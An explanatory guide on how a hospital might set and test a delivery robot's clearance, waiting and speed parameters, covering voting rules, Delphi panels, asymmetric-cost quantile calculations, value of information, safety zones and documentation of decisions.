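*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* extends the rules to voters with different weights, but if the hospital bases the weights on how much people say they mind, they can exaggerate that instead of the distance. It is safer to base the weights on something the hospital can check, such as whether a person uses crutches, and to decide in advance how much that counts.

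The median also loses its protection against false answers when a person's preferences have two peaks. A wheelchair user might be happy with a robot that drives on without pausing, or with one that waits ten seconds until she has gone by. A three-second pause could be the worst choice for her, because the robot would start moving just as she began to steer around it. If the median would otherwise be three seconds, she may do better by claiming to want whichever extreme she thinks could be chosen.

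Several linked parameters cause another problem. Three people might want these settings:

| Person | Speed | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 m/s | 0.8 m |
| B | 0.6 m/s | 1.5 m |
| C | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m |
| Median of each column | 0.6 m/s | 0.8 m |

Nobody asked for the combination in the last row. A accepted 0.8 metres only from a robot half as fast, and B wanted almost twice as much room at 0.6 metres per second, so two of the three would probably find the robot too close. The extension of the median rules to several parameters assumes that preferences are separable, which here would mean that a person's favourite clearance doesn't depend on the speed, but the research on passing distances suggests that it does depend on it. The hospital could fix the speed first and then ask about clearance, although whoever chose the speed would also influence the clearance. Or it could have people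 choose between complete settings that they have seen in action.

### Separate settings and protective floors

People who want different distances don't always have to agree on a single number, because the robot could leave each person as much room as that person wants. *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* starts from the observation that older adults differ in the distance they prefer from a robot. Users of its system indicate when an approaching virtual robot has reached a comfortable distance, and the system builds a separate model for each person.

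Personal settings are more practical in one person's home than in a hospital corridor, where the robot has to recognise the patient to apply her setting and visitors won't have one. Nine of the people Han and colleagues interviewed doubted that a robot could move around them properly, given how differently mobility aids move. When two people are nearby, the robot has to keep the larger clearance, which may delay a delivery that someone else is waiting for. The hospital still needs a default for everyone the robot doesn't recognise.

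A protective floor is a minimum that no vote or personal setting can reduce. It suits cases where a few people could suffer serious harm and the others would lose only time. It limits how much a minority can lose, though it doesn't bring people's wishes closer together. A floor also works with strategy-proof voting. To set a floor of 1.4 metres in the entrance hall, the organiser can use six phantoms, three at 1.4 metres and three at 5. The median of the 11 votes is then 1.4, and it would rise above the floor only if at least three people wanted more. The two additional phantoms are needed to keep the floor in place even if everyone wants less room.

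Floors protect people only if the number is strict enough. Pennsylvania's law on delivery robots, which Han and colleagues describe, limits them to 12 miles per hour and 500 pounds without cargo. The speed limit is three times the speed of the robots at Northern Arizona University. A robot at this limit covers more than five metres every second, so the law gives little protection to a pedestrian with a cane.

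Changing the robot's behaviour sometimes helps more than adjusting the disputed distance. In the *Look Further* pilot study, some people were anxious about a robot that kept to one side of the corridor throughout, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position. Participants preferred one that visibly moved aside for them. Nine of Han and colleagues' participants wanted robots to announce themselves when turning, changing speed or approaching. If patients want 1.5 metres mainly because they can't predict what the robot will do, a signal might make them comfortable with a distance closer to the one the porters want. The engineer can test this by repeating the passes with the signal switched on.

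### Delphi rounds and discussion

Delphi is a way of collecting opinions without a meeting. According to *Protocol for a Delphi consensus exercise*, panel members answer anonymously, see a controlled summary of the group's answers and then answer again, usually over three rounds. Anonymity could help on a ward, where a healthcare assistant may hesitate to contradict a consultant.

Some evidence suggests that answers converge. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, panel members disagreed about seven statements in the first round and only two in the third. But two people did not reply in the second round, and since both disagreed with one of the statements, their absence made the panel look more united than it was. If the patients who find the robot most upsetting are also the most likely to drop out, a Delphi exercise will show more agreement because they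 have left.

Answers can also stop changing while people still disagree. The panel in *Global health governance performance during Covid-19, what needs to be changed?* rated statements from 1 to 7 and saw the average and spread after each round. The ratings hardly changed after the first round, and only one person changed any scores after the second. The researchers took this as a sign of consensus. But if the five people in the entrance hall gave the same answers for three rounds, those answers would be stable and would still range from 0.8 to 2.5 metres.

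Showing people the average may pull their answers towards it, as the starting amounts did with the museum visitors. That would be a poor reason to agree, particularly if the answers form two clusters and the average suits neither group. The engineer can reduce the problem by showing every answer with the reason for it.

A panel also needs its own threshold for agreement. In *Targeted temperature control following traumatic brain injury*, 18 panel members decided how to manage patients' temperature. The organisers had set the thresholds beforehand, requiring 16 members to agree for a strong consensus and 14 for a moderate one. Under the same rule, an 18-member ward panel could report a strong consensus on 70 centimetres even if the two members who objected were the only ones on crutches.

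Face-to-face discussion can show people that they were picturing different situations. For *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians separately scored the severity of stigmatising passages in AI reasoning. When their scores differed by more than one point, the researchers clarified the simple cases and the clinicians discussed the rest. They agreed on a new score for most of these, and the researchers averaged the two scores for the few that remained. Some discussions revealed situations that the scoring guide didn't cover, so the researchers updated it. An updated guide is better evidence of a shared understanding than a changed score alone, since one clinician may have given way to the other.

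Discussion is less likely to help when people have different values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that qualified psychiatrists did not reach a reliable consensus on whether AI answers were therapeutically appropriate. The researchers attribute this to different professional frameworks and values. More rounds might have changed some scores, but a psychiatrist who puts a patient's independence first and one who puts safety first would still have reason to disagree. On the ward, someone with the authority to decide then has to choose between late medicines and patients' unease, and should record who objected and why.

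*Web(er) of Hate* counted eight datasets whose makers held meetings to resolve disagreements and nine whose makers threw out disputed items. Disputed items are the most informative ones for finding a threshold. An engineer who discarded every pass that people on the ward disagreed about might be left with passes at 20 centimetres and at two metres, and no evidence about where between them to set the threshold.

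## Choosing a number and testing it before release

By now the engineer may have a good estimate of how much room a patient wants, but must enter a single number in the robot's configuration file. The middle of the estimate is often the wrong setting, because passing too close and keeping too far away do different amounts of harm.

### When the two errors have different costs

Suppose a patient's threshold θ is probably about 1.0 metre, and the engineer's uncertainty about it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Each metre by which the robot falls short of her threshold costs *k*, in fright and risk. Each metre beyond it costs *h*, in delay. The expected cost of a pass at setting *d* is

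$$\text{cost}(d) = k\,\mathrm{E}[\max(0,\theta-d)] + h\,\mathrm{E}[\max(0,d-\theta)]$$

where E means the average over the values that θ might have. To find the lowest cost, let *F*(*d*) be the probability that her threshold is at or below *d*, and imagine raising *d* by a centimetre.

- If her threshold is above *d*, which has probability 1 − *F*(*d*), the extra centimetre saves a hundredth of *k*.
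- If her threshold is below *d*, which has probability *F*(*d*), it wastes a hundredth of *h*.

The engineer should keep raising *d* until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

$$k\,(1-F(d)) = h\,F(d) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(d) = \frac{k}{k+h}$$

If *k* is 4 and *h* is 1, *F*(*d*) should be 0.8. On a bell curve, 80 percent of the area lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so *d* is 1.0 + 0.84 × 0.2, or about 1.17 metres. The expected loss per pass is then 0.28 units, compared with 0.40 at the best estimate of 1.0 metre.

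Someone has to choose the ratio, here 4 to 1, but a rough figure is enough because the distance changes little with it. A ratio of 2 to 1 gives 1.09 metres and 8 to 1 gives 1.24. The engineer can estimate the ratio by asking people to compare a close pass that keeps a delivery on time with a wider one that makes it late.

Shopkeepers have the same problem when they decide how many newspapers to order, since unsold copies are worthless the next day. In experiments on this "newsvendor problem", people order too close to the average demand. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, found the same bias in three older language models, even when the models had the formula. GPT-4's orders were up to 70 percent further from the best order than people's were, while GPT-4o's were close to the best. An engineer should therefore calculate the quantile with a line of code rather than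 rely on a person's or a model's estimate.

The formula also needs a starting estimate that doesn't already include a safety margin. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) warns that people asked for their "best" forecast may give an average, a median or some other quantile, depending on which errors they want to avoid. An expert who suggests 1.0 metre may already have added a margin, and the quantile rule would then add a second. It is better to ask her for a range and add the margin openly.

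### When harm is not proportional

A linear cost means that falling 20 centimetres short is exactly twice as bad as falling 10 short. That may be wrong. Perhaps the first few centimetres hardly matter, or perhaps any shortfall at all makes a patient lose her balance. Gneiting shows that the best single number depends on the shape of the cost. With the same estimate of 1.0 metre, the results are:

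| Cost of too little room | Cost of too much room | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units per metre | 1 unit per metre | 1.17 m |
| 4 units times the square of the shortfall | 1 unit times the square of the excess | 1.11 m |
| 4 units for any shortfall, however small | 1 unit per metre | 1.41 m |

The figure "4" appears in every row, but the last setting is 30 centimetres larger than the middle one. The engineer's question is both how much worse it is to be too close and whether a near miss is a smaller version of a collision or a different kind of event.

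### When the spread is between people

So far, the standard deviation of 0.2 metres has described uncertainty about one patient's threshold. Now suppose the engineer knows the exact thresholds of 100 patients, and these average 1.0 metre with the same standard deviation. The formula still gives 1.17 metres, but the remaining 20 percent is now twenty patients who get too little room every time the robot passes them, by an average of 11 centimetres. The formula allows this because the smaller distance saves time for everyone else.

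Whether that is acceptable is a moral question. The formula adds up harms across people, as if one patient getting medicine on time could make up for another being frightened. It also ignores how much more some people have at stake than others, as does the median, which is the result when *k* equals *h*.

The hospital can instead choose what share of patients to protect, then calculate the ratio that choice implies. Giving 95 percent of them enough room requires 1.33 metres. Since 0.95 = *k*/(*k* + *h*), this treats a metre too little as 19 times as bad as a metre too much. The manager can say whether she would rather defend that ratio to the porters or defend 4 to 1 to the twenty patients it would leave without enough room.

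### Whether another question is worth asking

The same costs show when to stop measuring. With a ratio of 4 to 1 and a normal distribution, the lowest expected cost is 1.4 times the standard deviation. Suppose the engineer can ask the patient to stop an approaching robot, and that her stopping distance varies around her true threshold with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. After *n* such measurements, the engineer's uncertainty falls to 0.2/√(*n* + 1). If the robot will pass her 100 times, the savings are:

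| Measurement | Standard deviation afterwards | Expected saving over 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.141 m | 8.2 units |
| Second | 0.115 m | 3.6 units |
| Third | 0.100 m | 2.2 units |
| Fourth | 0.089 m | 1.5 units |

If each measurement takes 3 units of her time and patience, the engineer should make only two. For a patient who goes home after ten passes, even the first measurement would save only 0.8 units.

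Knowing her threshold exactly would save 28 units over the 100 passes, so no test that costs more than that can be worthwhile. Decision theorists call this limit the expected value of perfect information. In an MIT lecture, Richard de Neufville suggested a stricter limit of half that amount, though he admitted he couldn't document the rule. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses the full value to model when people ask each other for clarification.

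A question can be informative and still have no value. Suppose the robot needs 90 centimetres to stop safely, and the engineer doesn't know whether a patient's threshold is 60 or 80. The patient's answer would settle this but wouldn't change the setting, because the robot needs more than either distance. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a broader condition, that an answer has no value as information if it doesn't change beliefs, authorisation or the value of later actions. On a ward, the engineer may be sure that the manager will approve 1.17 metres and still need to ask her, because her approval gives permission to use it.

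Researchers have begun to build this calculation into AI agents. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate how much each possible question would improve the final decision, subtract a penalty for asking, and act once no question was worth the penalty. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping. People still had to decide how much each outcome mattered, and the researchers made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal.

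Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a similar method on planning household tasks. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the agent often found no benefit in asking first. The users were simulated, and real people may be less willing to keep correcting a machine. Even so, the same principle suggests that most of the questions on the ward should be about clearance, where a mistake could cause a broken hip. If a wait proves too short, the manager can lengthen it after a week of complaints.

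### Cut-offs, penalties and zones

The robot's software can use *d* as a fixed cut-off, as the start of a penalty, or as the edge of a zone in which the robot behaves differently.

A fixed cut-off is the easiest to check. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the light curtains that factories commonly put around a robot, which stop it when anything crosses the beam. But with a fixed cut-off, a one-centimetre difference can separate full speed from a complete stop. If a patient walks beside the hospital robot at a distance of almost exactly *d*, small sensor errors will make the robot stop and start repeatedly. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a similar fault in choosing routes, where a robot facing two almost equally good corridors keeps switching between them at the entrance. A rule that ignores small reversals prevents this.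 For clearance, the robot could stop at 0.9 metres and start again only when the gap reaches 1.0 metres.

Fixed cut-offs also stop a robot when nobody is in danger. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) recorded the movements of a robot and nearby workers while the robot built ten motors, then replayed them under different rules. A rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of its table increased production time by 23 percent.

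A graded penalty avoids sudden changes. The planner adds 4 units for each metre by which the robot's distance from a person falls short of *d*, and looks for the plan with the lowest total. But any finite penalty can be outweighed. If waiting would add 2 units and *d* is 0.9 metres, the robot will pass someone at 45 centimetres, because the penalty is only 1.8. It will pass even closer as the medicines get later. RELAX's graded requirements carry the same risk if a planner just adds up their scores.

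One compromise is to use zones, and *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common version with a green area for full speed, a yellow area for reduced speed and a red area where the robot stops. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) compared several schemes on a robot arm. The arm performed best when it slowed if any part of the person came within a set distance and stopped only if their head came too close.

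The speed can also fall gradually across the zone. With the invented values used earlier for the safety distance, the hospital robot needs 0.42 metres of separation when it is standing still and 2.18 metres at 0.8 metres per second. Suppose its speed rises in a straight line between those distances:

$$v = 0.8 \times \frac{\mathit{dist}-0.42}{2.18-0.42}$$

At a gap of 1 metre, the straight-line rule gives a speed of 0.26 metres per second, while the full safety formula would allow 0.30. The rule never gives a higher speed than the formula allows, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. It is also much easier for a safety inspector to check.

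Zones also create problems. The engineer must justify two distances instead of one, and a patient chatting in the yellow zone can keep the robot crawling for minutes. If the robot asks "May I pass?" there, it uses up people's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents whose tasks all rely on the same person, so a request on one task leaves less help for the others. A nurse responsible for several robots may start saying yes without looking, and at night there may be nobody to answer.

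### When no move satisfies every rule

Parameters that seem reasonable separately can together leave the robot with no permitted action. If it must keep 0.9 metres from everyone and two people approach from opposite ends of a narrow corridor, it breaks the rule whether it moves or stands still. Stopping can also be unsafe. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a hospital robot in a corridor that oncoming stretchers fill. If the robot stops, it blocks them, and if it retreats along the corridor, they catch up. The program instead looks for a doorway within range, sends the robot into that room until the stretchers have gone, and then resumes the delivery.

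A better shape can help more than a smaller number. Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments*, point out that an equal distance in every direction is needlessly strict for a robot that is longer than it is wide. They used an ellipse fitted to the body of a four-legged robot, which walked through narrow underground corridors. An obstacle is acceptable if

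$$\left(\frac{x}{a_x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{y}{a_y}\right)^2 \ge 1$$

where *x* is how far ahead it is and *y* how far to the side. If *a*<sub>*x*</sub> is 1.2 metres and *a*<sub>*y*</sub> is 0.7, an obstacle 0.8 metres to the side is acceptable, but one 0.8 metres straight ahead is not. The hospital would need to test both numbers with patients, since this ellipse prevents collisions and wasn't meant to measure comfort.

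If the rules still conflict, someone has to rank them before release. The ranking might let the robot sacrifice punctuality first and comfort second, but never the distance it needs to stop.

### Varying the number

Before testing on people, the engineer can change *d* step by step and see which outcomes change. In the two-metre corridor, suppose everyone keeps to the walls. A person walking alone leaves a gap of 1.0 metre, a patient with a drip stand 0.7, and a patient with a nurse beside her 0.5. The outcomes are:

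| Setting of *d* | Person alone | Patient with drip stand | Patient with nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.50 m | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.51 to 0.70 m | Passes | Passes | Backs out |
| 0.71 to 1.00 m | Passes | Backs out | Backs out |
| Above 1.00 m | Backs out | Backs out | Backs out |

Under these conditions, choosing 0.8 or 0.9 for *d* makes no difference, but moving from 0.70 to 0.71 changes whether the robot backs out when it meets a patient with a drip stand. A setting of exactly 0.70 is fragile because a one-centimetre sensor error could change the result.

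The quantile rule's 1.17 metres falls in the last row, where the robot can't pass anyone. The rule doesn't account for this because it applies the same penalty to every extra metre, while in this corridor the actual penalty jumps at three distances. The hospital could keep 1.17 metres for the entrance hall. In the corridor, the robot could pass slowly at just under a metre or wait in a doorway.

The engineer should also test combinations of parameters, because changing only the clearance would not reveal other problems, such as the two-second wait that freezes the robot at visiting time.

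### Testing just either side

Next, the engineer can run cases just above and just below the number. With *d* at 1.17 metres, the robot should accept a gap of 1.18 metres and refuse one of 1.16. These cases catch a value entered in the wrong unit, or a distance measured from the robot's centre instead of its edge. They would also have exposed the confusion in the two-signal formula between a fall *of* 0.5 and a level *below* 0.5.

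Checking for contradictions can't replace these tests. The tool that Chakraborty and colleagues used for the dressing robot ignores probabilities when it looks for conflicts, so it would treat 0.9 and 0.1 the same way.

Recorded encounters from the ward make good test cases, and the engineer can replay the same ones under several settings so that differences between a busy Monday and a quiet Sunday don't affect the comparison. But the people in a recording can't react to the new setting. A patient who stepped aside for a robot at 70 centimetres will step aside again in the replay, even if she might have walked straight on had the robot stayed farther away. Replays are therefore more reliable for counting how often the robot would stop than for predicting what people would do.

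### Showing people the behaviour

The people affected should then see what the number does, because if they were only asked "Do you agree to 1.17 metres?", they might say yes to be polite. For example, a patient with a drip stand could watch the robot pass her at 0.70 and back out at 0.71, then say which she would prefer every day. She should also hear how late the medicines were each time. The engineer should not mention the figures, so that nobody defends a number they suggested earlier.

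Published studies of this step are hard to find, so the case for it rests on related evidence, such as people's tendency to approve written rules whether or not they are valid. Even if all 20 patients in a small trial accept the robot's behaviour, as many as 14 percent of patients could still object, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which would be 70 people a year on a ward that treats 500.

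### Tests that changed a requirement

The clearest example of a test changing a distance comes from factories. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, put cameras in two working robot cells and recorded where people went over several shifts. For each possible stopping distance, they calculated the highest safe speed, replayed the recorded movements and counted how often the robot would have stopped. They then chose the distance with the lowest value of

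$$c_s\,\lambda + c_p\left(1-\frac{v}{v_{\text{nom}}}\right)$$

Here λ is the rate of stops, *v* is the highest safe speed at that distance, *v*<sub>nom</sub> is the robot's normal speed, *c*<sub>*s*</sub> is the cost of a stop and *c*<sub>*p*</sub> is the cost of running slowly. A larger zone lets the robot move faster but causes more stops, because more passers-by enter it.

In one cell, the method reduced the distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, which still met the safety requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across the two cells, but with so few cells, other changes on the shop floor could explain part of the increase. Both terms in the formula measure lost production time, so a worker who dislikes having the robot 31 centimetres closer doesn't affect the result unless she moves somewhere else. A hospital that copied the method would need to add a term for patients'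 discomfort.

The researchers proposed the new distance to the safety engineer, and the software never applied it automatically. Even so, the companies were reluctant to reopen a safety plan that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change meant another risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German firms that install robots, in which 66 percent expected safety data to help with risk assessment but only 32 percent thought it worthwhile to reassess a robot already in use. This reluctance is a good reason to test the number before release, while it is still easy to change.

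The search for contradictions in the dressing robot's requirements also showed that four of the six groups didn't properly specify the robot's starting state. Chakraborty and colleagues left that for future work. The hospital robot could have the same gap, because its rule about waiting after someone passes doesn't cover a person who is already standing beside it when a nurse switches it on.

### What to record

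An engineer who records only "1.17" loses the spread of values behind it. *Modeling uncertain requirements* (Block, 2024) describes a way to keep that spread. Suppose an expert puts the probability that a system must respond in under five seconds at 25 to 60 percent. Block's method records 25 percent for the requirement, 40 percent against it and 35 percent as unknown. A single estimate of 42 percent would hide the difference between what is unknown and what the evidence supports or opposes.

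Ten engineers on a car project contributed about 120 such statements about 31 requirements. When the software combined them, two types of electronic connection looked surprisingly likely. The team found that nobody had made a statement about those two, and added the missing statements. For another requirement, Block concluded that the engineers' own expectations were wrong because they had underestimated the dependencies between the quantities. In both cases he explained the mismatch without faulting the method, so the project is weak evidence that the method's probabilities are accurate. It does show that being able to trace a strange result to its source is useful.

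The record also needs to say who made the decision. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, propose that software teams record why a change exists, who authorised it, how they verified it, what happened in use and who accepted the remaining risk. Their framework is still untested, but Tesla's filing shows the problem, since it gave a limit of 5.6 mph with no reason. For the hospital's entrance hall, an entry with invented results might be:

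| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 1.17 m, from the nearest part of the robot or its load to the person or their walking aid |
| Source | Yes-or-no judgments of real passes, then the quantile rule at 4 to 1 |
| People asked | 20 patients, six of them on crutches; no children and nobody with dementia |
| Spread | Average 1.0 m, standard deviation 0.2 m |
| Valid for | Passing people head-on at up to 0.35 m/s with a linen load |
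| Tests | Correct at 1.16 and 1.18 m; 16 of 20 patients accepted the behaviour |
| Decided by | Ward manager, who chose the ratio; four patients wanted up to 1.4 m |
| Review if | The load, speed, software or patient group changes; the robot touches anyone; more than 2 in 100 people step aside; or a year passes |

The review conditions need numbers too. "Review if there are many complaints" would put a vague term back into the file, and the staff probably wouldn't start arguing about what "many" means until something had gone wrong.
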